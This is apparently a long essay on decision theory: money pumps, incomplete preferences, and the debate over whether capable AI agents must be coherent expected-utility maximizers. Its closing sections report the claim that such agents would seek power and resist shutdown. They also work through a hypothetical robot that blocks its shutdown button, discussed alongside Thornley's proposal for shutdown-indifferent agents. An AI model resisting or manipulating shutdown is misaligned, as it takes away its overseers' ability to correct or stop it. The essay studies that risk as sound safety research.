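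Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by adding up probabilities inward from the best and worst outcomes. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the agent ignores a very good outcome when her chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and she treats very bad outcomes the same way. She uses the ignored outcomes only to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, and it agrees with ordinary averaging in most everyday cases.

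Near the threshold, however, her preferences are hard to defend. She prefers saving one person with a probability just above one in 100,000 to saving 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below it. She is also as reckless as before about chances slightly above the threshold. If utility is unbounded, she will give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. He argues that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore nearly impossible ones. Wilkinson replies that the same argument would apply to Smith's rule. If we may ignore probabilities below some number $\varepsilon$, we may also ignore those slightly above it, and by repeating the step we could ignore everything.

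Risks that are negligible one at a time can also add up. Suppose a woman takes a shortcut to work that has a one-in-200,000 chance of killing her, and she ignores the danger every morning because it is below her threshold. Over 50 years of daily trips, her chance of dying on the shortcut is about 9 percent. That is far above her threshold, so her choice depends on whether she evaluates each trip separately or all of them as a single plan.

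Ignoring small probabilities protects an agent from Pascal's mugger. But according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that it doesn't remove the case for giving great weight to the distant future. Whether it does must depend partly on how large the relevant probabilities are. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe is above most thresholds for ignoring probabilities.

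Beckstead and Thomas show that someone unsure whether utility should be bounded can't compromise if she also handles that uncertainty by maximizing expected utility. They assume that she weakly prefers one option to another whenever every theory she takes seriously ranks it at least as high, and strictly prefers it if at least one of those theories ranks it higher. Her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If even one of them is unbounded, so is the sum, and she is reckless even if she is almost certain that she shouldn't be.

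## Transitivity and completeness: can violators be exploited?

Most disputes about independence and continuity concern risk. Transitivity and completeness apply even to choices without risk, and the usual defense of them is a money-pump argument.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. As Gustafsson retells it, a university dean has three contracts for a new recruit. Contract A makes him a full professor at \$5,000 a year, B an associate professor at \$5,500, and C an assistant professor at \$6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him only \$500. But he prefers C to A, because he thinks the extra \$1,000 outweighs the prestige. He already has contract A, and the dean charges \$20 for each exchange.

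| Trade | He gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | \$20 |
| 2 | C | B | \$40 |
| 3 | B | A | \$60 |

He now has his first contract back but is \$60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades. The pump works only if he is willing to pay something to get what he prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would still prefer it if he had to pay a small enough amount for it.

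The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees the whole scheme coming can avoid it. The recruit can do this by reasoning backward from the last trade. He would accept the third trade, because he prefers A to B even if it costs another \$20. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave him with A and a bill of \$60, and he would rather stop at C with a bill of \$20. So he accepts the first trade, refuses the second and ends up with a contract he prefers to the one he started with.

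### Paying first

Gustafsson answers with a pump, published with Wlodek Rabinowicz in 2020, in which the fee comes at the start. The recruit has contract A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers.

1. He can pay \$20 to keep A, and the dean will make no further offers.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B without a fee.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange A for C without a fee.

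At the third offer he would take C. Knowing this, he would take B at the second, because he prefers B to C. At the first offer he must therefore either pay \$20 to keep A or end up with B, so he pays. Yet he could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Backward reasoning often assumes, doubtfully, that an agent would still trust his own judgment at a point he could reach only by making a mistake. This pump doesn't need that assumption. Suppose he could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. He would then be thinking clearly at the third offer and take C, so refusing B would have been a mistake after all. So if refusing the first offer isn't a mistake, he will take B at the second. But he prefers paying \$20 for A to having B, so refusing the first offer is a mistake too.

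One could object that paying is the best the recruit can do, since he can't rely on himself to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible, but blames the cyclic preferences, because nothing else prevents the recruit from keeping A. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed that the recruit should avoid any option that could lead, through permissible choices, to a result he would never pick from the full list of results. He would then refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that this refusal is still a mistake by the argument above. A resolute recruit could plan to refuse everything, but at the last offer he would have to keep A while preferring C, which is as hard to justify as taking the sure million in the Allais tree.

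The case against strict cycles therefore looks strong. But Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that the classic pump doesn't cover other violations of transitivity. For example, the woman who ignores differences of a dollar or less has no strict cycle. She prefers \$1.60 to nothing, but finds \$0.80 as good as either. Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases in 2010 by combining the outcomes into gambles.

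| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble G | \$1.60 | \$0 | \$0.80 |
| Gamble H | \$0 | \$0.80 | \$1.60 |
| Gamble K | \$0.80 | \$1.60 | \$0 |

Gamble G is better than H on ticket 1 and equally good on the other two. Suppose one gamble must be better than another if it is at least as good on every ticket and better on one. She then prefers G to H and, by the same reasoning, H to K and K to G, so the dean can exploit her.

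The argument depends mostly on the dominance principle. If the tickets are equally likely, all three gambles give the same chances of the same prizes, so anyone who cares only about prizes and chances must find them equally good. The principle then contradicts her preferences before anyone offers her a trade. She could reject the principle and rank the gambles by expected money, which would leave her with no cycle.

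### Gaps and small improvements

Suppose a woman can become a surgeon or a cellist and prefers neither career to the other. She may be indifferent between them, or she may have a *preferential gap*, meaning she considers neither at least as good as the other. We can't tell which from a single choice.

The *small-improvement test* can distinguish indifference from a gap in her preferences. If she were indifferent between the two careers, adding \$1,000 a year to the surgeon's salary would make her prefer surgery to the cello. If she still has no preference between them, although she prefers the better-paid surgical post to the original one, she has a gap. The test assumes that her preferences are transitive, since it infers a preference about the cello from a preference about the two surgical posts.

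Gustafsson's definition of a gap requires this insensitivity to small changes, since otherwise completeness would have no practical consequences. Relabeling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps, and changing nothing else, would not make her easier to exploit.

Gaps can also involve lotteries. Gustafsson cites an example by Robert Aumann in which someone compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. He prefers the cocoa if coffee is very likely and the lottery if coffee is very unlikely. He may have no preference over a range of probabilities in between, with no exact point where the two are equally good. Aumann thought completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

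A defender of completeness might say that the surgeon simply hasn't thought enough. Sometimes this is true, and Gustafsson's account of preference allows for it. He takes a preference to be a disposition to mentally rank two options when comparing them, so a person can have complete preferences over options she has never considered, much as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store. On this account, the surgeon's preferences have a gap only if, after comparing the two careers, she would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

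Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that valuable things are always comparable, but in more ways than people usually suppose. Completeness still fails if the surgeon's and the cellist's careers stand in some relation other than better, worse or equally good, because then neither is at least as good as the other.

### Many utilities, the same probabilities

Completeness is the easiest of the four axioms to drop without losing the structure of the theorem. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, found a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers it. But this function also ranks pairs of lotteries that the agent does not rank, so we can't recover her preferences from it. In 1964 Aumann corrected another of his theorems, which was false as first stated, by strengthening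 its continuity condition.

A set of utility functions, like that of the couple who must agree on a trip, represents the gaps as well. For finitely many outcomes, suppose every lottery is at least as good as itself, and preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that there is then a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

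$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i) \quad\text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U},$$

where $A$ gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ and $B$ gives it with probability $q_i$. The converse also holds, and their theorem extends to many infinite sets of prizes. The choice of continuity condition matters for still more general cases. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, Herstein and Milnor's condition is enough if the space has countably many dimensions, but not always if it has more.

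The woman with two careers might have these two utility functions.

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1 | 0.7 |
| Surgeon with the raise | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Cellist | 0.7 | 1 |
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clerk | 0 | 0 |

The two functions rank surgeon and cellist differently, so she has a gap between them, and the raise is too small to close it. She also has a gap between teaching and each of the other two careers. But a fair coin toss between surgeon and cellist is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 under both functions, so she prefers the toss to teaching even though she prefers neither career to teaching.

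Each function still weights outcomes by their probabilities. A 0.6 chance of becoming a surgeon, and otherwise a clerk, is worth 0.6 under the first function and 0.42 under the second, and halving the chance halves both values. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by the same factor under every function, so it can't reverse a preference. She therefore can't prefer both A to B and D to C in the Allais table.

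Gaps in preference can also come from beliefs. Someone may, for example, prefer one bet on Ellsberg's urn to another only if every probability function in her set favors it. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) distinguishes this indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes, where the agent has one probability function but a set of utility functions. The paper shows that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when they fit one of these two cases. In both cases, the agent compares options by their probability-weighted average utilities, but each option can have more than one such average.

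### A pump without pressure

An agent with gaps in its preferences may be vulnerable to a simple money pump. Let $A^+$ be the surgical post with the raise, $A$ the post without it, and $B$ the cello. The woman starts with $A^+$.

1. Someone offers her $B$ in exchange for $A^+$. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. He then offers her $A$ in exchange for $B$. She has no preference between these either, so she may accept again.

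She has lost the raise and gained nothing. But unlike the recruit with cyclic preferences, she could have refused both trades without acting against a preference. If she accepts only the first, she ends up with the cello, which is no worse for her than what she had. Gustafsson calls a pump of this kind *non-forcing* and doesn't think it is enough to refute her preferences.

He argues that she should refuse the first trade because it can't get her anything she prefers to $A^+$ and could lead to something worse. This caution protects her from the simple pump, but he then designs another pump that exploits it. In this one, she starts with the surgical post without the raise and knows that up to four offers will follow.

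| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon, minus \$1,000 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Surgeon, minus \$2,000 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Cellist | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Cellist, minus \$1,000 | She remains a surgeon and pays nothing |

At the fourth offer she has a gap, so she might choose either option. At the third, refusing could leave her a cellist with \$1,000 less, which is worse than accepting, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to accepting, so the cautious choice is to accept. At the second offer she therefore compares being a cellist with being a surgeon who has lost \$2,000, and because she has a gap here too, she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then cost her \$2,000 and can't lead to anything she prefers to accepting, so the cautious choice is to pay the \$1,000, even though she could have kept the post without paying anything.

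### Remembering what one turned down

She can avoid exploitation with a policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the first pump, she won't take $A$ after turning down $A^+$, so she keeps the cello.

The policy also blocks Gustafsson's second pump. At the fourth offer she has already turned down the cello without a fee, so she won't take it with one, and she remains a surgeon. At the third offer she can choose freely between surgeon and cellist. At the second she has already turned down the surgeon's post at a cost of \$1,000, so she won't take it at \$2,000. Refusing the first offer will therefore leave her a surgeon or a cellist without a fee. Being a surgeon without a fee is better than paying \$1,000 to remain one, and being a cellist without a fee is not worse, so if she is cautious, she will now refuse to pay.

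If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, the policy never requires her to choose against a preference. Suppose it forbids $X$ because $X$ is worse than some $Z$ that she turned down, and the only other option is $Y$. The policy would go against her preferences only if $Y$ were worse than $X$, and then, by transitivity, $Y$ would also be worse than $Z$. Since both remaining options would be worse than $Z$, an agent with foresight would have taken $Z$. An unexpected offer could upset this reasoning, as could a swindler who knows more than she does, but Gustafsson agrees that losing to someone better informed need not be irrational.

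In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent carries out her plan unless she prefers not to. He accepts that the policy never makes her choose against a preference, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the policy, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between remaining a surgeon and paying \$1,000 to become a cellist. She had ruled out paying because she could have become a cellist for free. That is no longer possible, so Gustafsson asks why paying would now be irrational.

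Perhaps it wouldn't be, but she can still follow the policy. If she knows she will, she has no reason to pay \$1,000 at the start to protect herself from a choice she won't make. Gustafsson holds that she should take the precaution even if she is certain how she will break the tie. This is the least convincing step in his argument. His objection to honoring sunk costs is also weaker here than against the resolute agent, because she has no present preference that honoring them would override, and she has to break the tie somehow.

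The result also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the usual form of independence all assume completeness, although his arguments against strict cycles and the Allais choices don't.

### Does she still have gaps?

Someone might object that the policy saves her only by making her act as if her preferences were complete. This may be right within a single series of trades. If she gives up $A^+$ for the cello and then refuses $A$, she has acted like someone who likes the cello best.

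The difference between a gap and complete preferences can show up when she chooses without having turned anything down beforehand. Suppose she sometimes takes the cello over $A^+$ in such a choice. If her preferences were complete and transitive, the cello would have to be at least as good as $A^+$ and therefore better than $A$, so she would never take $A$ over the cello. If she has a gap, she may take $A$ over the cello on one occasion and the cello over $A^+$ on another.

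If she never gets a fresh start, the difference becomes harder to see. Each option she turns down rules out everything worse than it, so the policy settles more and more of her choices. But these choices depend on which offers came first and how she happened to respond. Once she has turned down $A^+$, she will never exchange the cello for $A$, though she could have done so if nobody had offered her $A^+$. A ranking inferred from her later choices would therefore partly reflect her history of offers and responses.

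If a preference is only a disposition to choose, her preferences change as she turns options down, and some of her preferential gaps close. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, as most philosophers think, the policy closes none of the gaps. She refuses $A$ because she once turned down $A^+$, but she still doesn't think the cello is better than $A$.

Completing an agent's preferences also doesn't guarantee that she will maximize expected utility. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, an agent has a set of utility functions for money. Each function gives a sure sum that is as good as a given lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these sums, so her preferences are complete. A sure million is worth a million under every function, but the value of a gamble can vary between them, so her caution counts only against the gamble. She can therefore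 make the Allais choices and violate independence, even though maximizing the expected utility of any one of her functions would satisfy it.

### The case for comparability

One argument for completeness relies on the meaning of words like "better" rather than on trades. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability. If two things are each at least as good as itself, then one of them is at least as good as the other, and the same holds for "tall", "heavy" and other such words. In a companion paper, they note that specialists in the meaning of these expressions widely assume the principle, although many philosophers reject it.

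One argument for Comparability is that we need it to explain why certain inferences seem obviously valid. Suppose someone says that one soup isn't as good as another. It seems to follow that the second soup is better. But if the soups were incomparable, the first statement would be true and the second false.

Another of their arguments starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. We can choose a standard for a good career that the surgical post meets with the raise and just misses without it. If the cello meets the standard too, it is better than the post without the raise. If it doesn't, the post with the raise is better than the cello. Either way, the cello is comparable with at least one version of the post, although the small-improvement test seemed to show that it was comparable with neither.

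A defender of gaps can deny that the cello must either meet such a fine standard or miss it. She could also reject the principle by arguing that a career can be good in a way that doesn't make it better than every career that falls short. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility of incomparable values. A drawback of the first reply is that it makes the gap look like vagueness. Perhaps one career is better, or they are equally good, but the word "better" isn't precise enough to settle which.

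Comparability is a claim about ordinary comparatives, however, and decision theory can define its own relation. "At least as good under every one of her utility functions" is clear, and neither the surgeon's career nor the cellist's stands in that relation to the other. If Dorr and colleagues are right, we may have to say that it is indeterminate which career she wants more, rather than that she wants neither at least as much as the other. She could still treat a \$1,000 raise as too small to decide the matter. Their argument gives her no reason to stop, because a fact about the word "better" doesn't determine how she should choose when she has no settled view of which career is better.

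## The argument that capable AI agents must maximize expected utility

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that people ought to satisfy the axioms. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use them to predict that capable AI agents will satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out this *coherence argument* roughly as follows:

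1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

People who accept the conclusion often add that such agents will probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down, because doing so helps with many different goals. On this view, building another kind of agent would do little good, because if it became capable enough, it would notice its losses and turn itself into a maximizer.

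### Taxis, apples and pennies

Thornley traces the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in 2007 to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from the assumption that an agent has no "vulnerabilities", meaning ways to lose resources without benefit. In one of Omohundro's examples, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

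Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, retells this example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and extends the reasoning to trade-offs. In the trade-off example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

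Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. She paid four apples for each orange and then sold oranges for two and three apples, so no fixed rate of exchange explains her trades. According to Yudkowsky, if no consistent set of values fits a person's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left that person with more fruit. Alice can avoid such losses without thinking about prices, but only if she trades as if she had consistent ones.

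Yudkowsky then uses apples to make de Finetti's point that an agent's weights for uncertain outcomes must add up to 1. An agent that gave heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7 would trade a whole apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way the coin landed, because it would value that promise at 1.04 apples.

This doesn't establish expected utility, however. The decision weights in Buchak's theory also add up to 1, so her risk-avoidant agents would refuse that trade too. To exclude them, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais choices, in which a woman prefers a sure \$1 million to a 0.9 chance of \$5 million, but prefers a 0.45 chance of \$5 million to a 0.5 chance of \$1 million. A switch is set to the sure million, and someone is about to toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets whatever the switch selects. She pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble,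 since that gives her a 0.45 chance of \$5 million instead of a 0.5 chance of \$1 million. The coin lands tails, and she pays another penny to set it back.

Only a naive agent loses both pennies. A sophisticated one foresees the second payment and leaves the switch alone, and a resolute one moves it only once. A highly capable AI presumably wouldn't be naive, so the argument needs the more complex decision trees of Hammond and Gustafsson, which rest on disputed assumptions. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his examples are not proofs. He calls them intuitive reasons to think that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

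### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first premise. He goes through the results that people usually cite.

| Result | What it starts from | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Four axioms about lotteries with given probabilities | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Axioms about acts | The agent ranks acts by expected utility, for some probabilities |
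| Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory | Axioms about propositions | The agent ranks propositions by expected desirability |
| Cox's theorem | Axioms about degrees of belief | Degrees of belief have the same structure as probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent's prices for bets | Prices that break the laws of probability allow a sure loss |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility, for some probabilities |

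The first four results do not concern losses. If an agent violates completeness, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies that no utility function represents its preferences, but it does not imply that the agent will ever regret a trade. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also takes probabilities as given, but an AI agent deciding whether to run an unfamiliar program has to supply its own. Predicting how the agent will act therefore requires a theorem that derives probabilities.

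The complete class theorem does this, and it also concerns dominated strategies. Suppose an AI system has to treat a patient who has one of two diseases, and it can't find out which.

| Treatment | Utility if the patient has the first disease | Utility if the patient has the second |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

Neither X nor Y dominates Z, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected utility is 5 whichever disease the patient has. Z is also never the best choice, whatever the probabilities of the diseases. If the first disease has probability $p$, X is worth $10p$ and Y is worth $10(1-p)$, and one of these is always at least 5. Wald's theorem generalizes the example. With finitely many treatments and diseases, if no other choice or random mixture of choices dominates a given choice, that choice maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive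 probabilities to the diseases.

This gives the system probabilities without anyone stating them. But the theorem starts from a table of utilities and sets the utility of the coin toss to the average utility of its results. It therefore assumes that options with known chances are valued by their expected utility, and extends this to options with unknown chances. As Thornley points out, the theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps, because no single table of utilities describes such an agent's preferences.

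Thornley finds similar omissions in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated the absence of cycles as full transitivity. He also left out continuity. His argument for independence simplifies one by the economist Jerry Green, who had assumed all the other axioms.

The remaining arguments, the money pumps, depend on assumptions about how an agent acts over time as well as about its preferences. Thornley notes that when we use these arguments to predict how an advanced AI will behave, the crucial assumption is that its choices won't depend on the options it has already passed up. An AI with a memory could easily violate this assumption. For example, it could refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down, which would let it keep its incomplete preferences without being money-pumped.

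### The replies

Many people replied to Thornley on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place, and several objected to his title. They said that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is obviously about coherent preferences and can be called a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the first premise is false whatever the theorems are called.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem. He proposed to establish transitivity with the usual cycle of trades. For completeness, he would take any two goods that the agent doesn't rank and swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, since the agent has no reason to object. He would use the complete class theorem for the remaining steps. Thornley replied that the cycle of trades rules out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent with the policy about past options will object to some of the swaps.

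Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which no one can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, doesn't maximize expected utility and isn't dominated. He added that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money, not only by losing money. Another commenter answered that an agent can have a gap between an apple and a banana and still trade the apple for a banana and \$10,000. This seems right, since a gap usually covers only a limited range of trades. But it isn't the kind of example Yudkowsky asked for, and no one in the exchange described in detail a powerful agent with important gaps.

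Two other replies led Thornley to revise his view. In one, an agent turns down \$50 for a lottery ticket that it prefers, and the ticket wins only \$1. Someone then offers the agent \$40 for the dollar. Under the original policy, the agent must refuse, because \$40 is worse than the \$50 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this is absurd and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

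The other reply was that an agent with foresight can avoid losing money through its trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It chooses C over A, pays a penny to exchange C for B, and pays another to exchange B for A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that knew all the offers in advance would have taken A at the start, but Thornley has become less sure that we should assume such knowledge when predicting what an AI will do. Without that assumption, he thinks there may be reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences. He doesn't extend this to completeness, because an agent with complete preferences can also do badly if the offers surprise it, for instance by turning down a good option because it expects a better one that never comes.

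### A contract about pizza

An agent with incomplete preferences might do better by completing them, even if it can avoid exploitation without doing so. John Wentworth once argued that a group of agents with veto power over each other can have incomplete preferences without any loss. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such a group has a reason to complete its preferences.

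John and David share a pizza and replace it only if both prefer the new one. They disagree about three toppings.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can both gain from a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto.

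Suppose without a contract they end up with mushroom 40 percent of the time, anchovy 40 percent and pepperoni 20 percent. The contract turns some mushroom pizzas into anchovy and equally many anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, so the shares become 30, 40 and 30 percent. John's expected utility rises from 1.8 to 1.9 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a gap is insensitive to a small improvement, as this one is, some randomized contract of this kind offers a gain. They conclude that agents with such gaps will tend to commit to complete preferences.

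This argument is a sketch with several acknowledged problems. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They may disagree about which trades they are likely to be offered. New information may also change a pizza's trading value.

Thornley, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, objects that the argument covers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose a single agent with both utility functions has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can trade the mushroom for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto blocks the first trade, so the agent keeps the mushroom pizza. An agent that looks ahead can take the anchovy without first completing its preferences, because it can then choose between anchovy, which is no worse than mushroom, and pepperoni, which is better.

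However, to avoid every loss of the kind in the pizza example, the agent must choose a whole plan that no other plan beats under both utility functions. By the same reasoning as for the two diseases, if the agent can randomize among finitely many plans, any such plan maximizes a weighted sum of its utility functions, so within that one problem the agent acts just like one with complete preferences. A commenter on Thornley's post similarly suggested that the agent rolls a die to pick a utility function before each game and then plays by it, and Thornley thought this roughly right.

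How much this helps the coherence argument depends on what counts as one problem. If an AI plans its whole existence at once, a single set of weights will describe everything it does. But if it treats each task as a new problem, it can use different weights each time, so its behavior may not fit any single utility function.

### Avoiding losses in practice

The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that avoiding exploitation in practice requires less than satisfying the axioms. The axioms apply to every possible set of lotteries, but an agent faces only some of them. It may never meet anyone who knows its preferences well enough to design a money pump, and it can stop trading when it notices that its trades are leading back to where it started. A system that is good at forecasting could also avoid most such situations, and the few small losses that remained might do it less harm than the effort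 of working out a complete and consistent ranking of everything.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine much more intelligent than we are may still look coherent to us because we won't be able to spot its mistakes. This makes the conclusion a claim about what observers can detect. It could be useful, just as it is useful to assume that a chess engine makes good moves, but we know a chess engine's goal. If we don't know an AI's goals, we can infer little about what it will do next from our inability to find its mistakes.

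### Any behavior maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection that would apply even if both premises were true. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch on the floor. Let $h$ be a complete history of the world, including everything the robot does, and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot always does in } h \text{ what it would in fact do} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

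The robot is certain to get the maximum utility of 1 by twitching as it does. The same construction works for any behavior, so representing an agent as a maximizer doesn't exclude anything it might do. The probabilities have no effect here, since the robot gets a utility of 1 whatever happens. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

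This is a more extreme form of the redescription problem from the Allais choices. If outcomes can include the whole path that led to them, no series of trades has to count as a loss. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent wastes money if it cares about flavors, but if it cares about sequences of trades, this may be the one it likes best.

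The coherence argument therefore works only if there is a limit on what utility may depend on. If utility depends only on how much money and which flavor the agent has at the end, paying to switch flavors and ending up with the original one is a mistake. But the limit is a substantial assumption about what the agent wants, and it does not follow from any of the theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals.

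### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior is consistent with some utility function, but points out that coherence can make some behavior more likely without making the rest impossible. She also distinguishes what an agent does from what it wants. An outsider can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behavior, but the agent's actual preferences may conflict.

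Her example is an assistant program that handles a gym membership.

1. It agrees to pay \$5 a week for a membership.
2. It upgrades to one that costs \$7 and includes morning classes.
3. It accepts a discount of \$1 for using the gym only in the evenings.

It now pays \$6 a week for evening access only, although it could have had the ordinary membership for \$5. Perhaps it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the program prefers saving money and having better memberships, and weighs the two inconsistently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change. Its makers would have a similar reason to fix it, and a competitor that wasted less would have an advantage. Grace expects that these pressures would usually make an agent a more consistent and effective version of what it already was, and would rarely produce something like the twitching robot.

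This is a good answer to Shah if the question is what advanced AI will probably be like. It assumes that the AI already has preferences about things such as money, and Grace says that the argument may not apply to a system without preferences. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though engineers can change machines much faster than that.

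The pressure also seems stronger against some violations of the axioms than against others. The gym program has a clear reason to change because it throws money away. Grace imagines an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, and expects it to end up valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones. But its original attitude looks like a preferential gap, since small changes in the number of blue balls don't affect it. If the agent remembers the offers it has refused, it needn't waste any balls, so it is unclear what would push it toward a single exchange rate.

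### Agents that don't resist shutdown

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. He argues that earlier attempts failed because researchers had considered only agents with complete preferences, partly because they believed the coherence argument. In comments on LessWrong, he explains why complete preferences are a problem. A useful agent must prefer some results to others, such as making twelve chairs to making ten. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and both of these results. If it finds shutdown as good as making ten chairs, it prefers making twelve to shutdown, and may try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it finds shutdown as good as making twelve, it prefers shutdown to making ten, and may try to get itself shut down.

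An agent with a gap between shutdown and both results has neither motive. Thornley proposes training agents to have a preference between two courses of events only if the agent runs for the same length of time before shutdown in both. The agent would prefer twelve chairs to ten over the same period but would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. If it also satisfied a further principle, which Thornley expects advanced agents to satisfy, it would never give anything up to change the chances of being shut down at one time rather than another. He thinks this rule is simpler to learn than "don't manipulate shutdown" because it doesn't depend on what people count as manipulation.

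In a 2025 paper, Thornley developed the idea into a rule under which an agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of running for different lengths of time. Suppose a robot makes two chairs in a short run and ten in a long one, and has an even chance of each. Blocking the shutdown button would take the time needed to make one chair but raise the chance of a long run to 0.9. An ordinary maximizer blocks the button, because doing so raises the expected number of chairs from 6 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. Thornley's rule instead gives each length a fixed weight of one half whatever the robot does, even if the robot knows how its actions affect the chance of shutdown. Under those weights, blocking the button is worth 5 chairs and leaving it alone is worth 6, so the robot leaves it alone.

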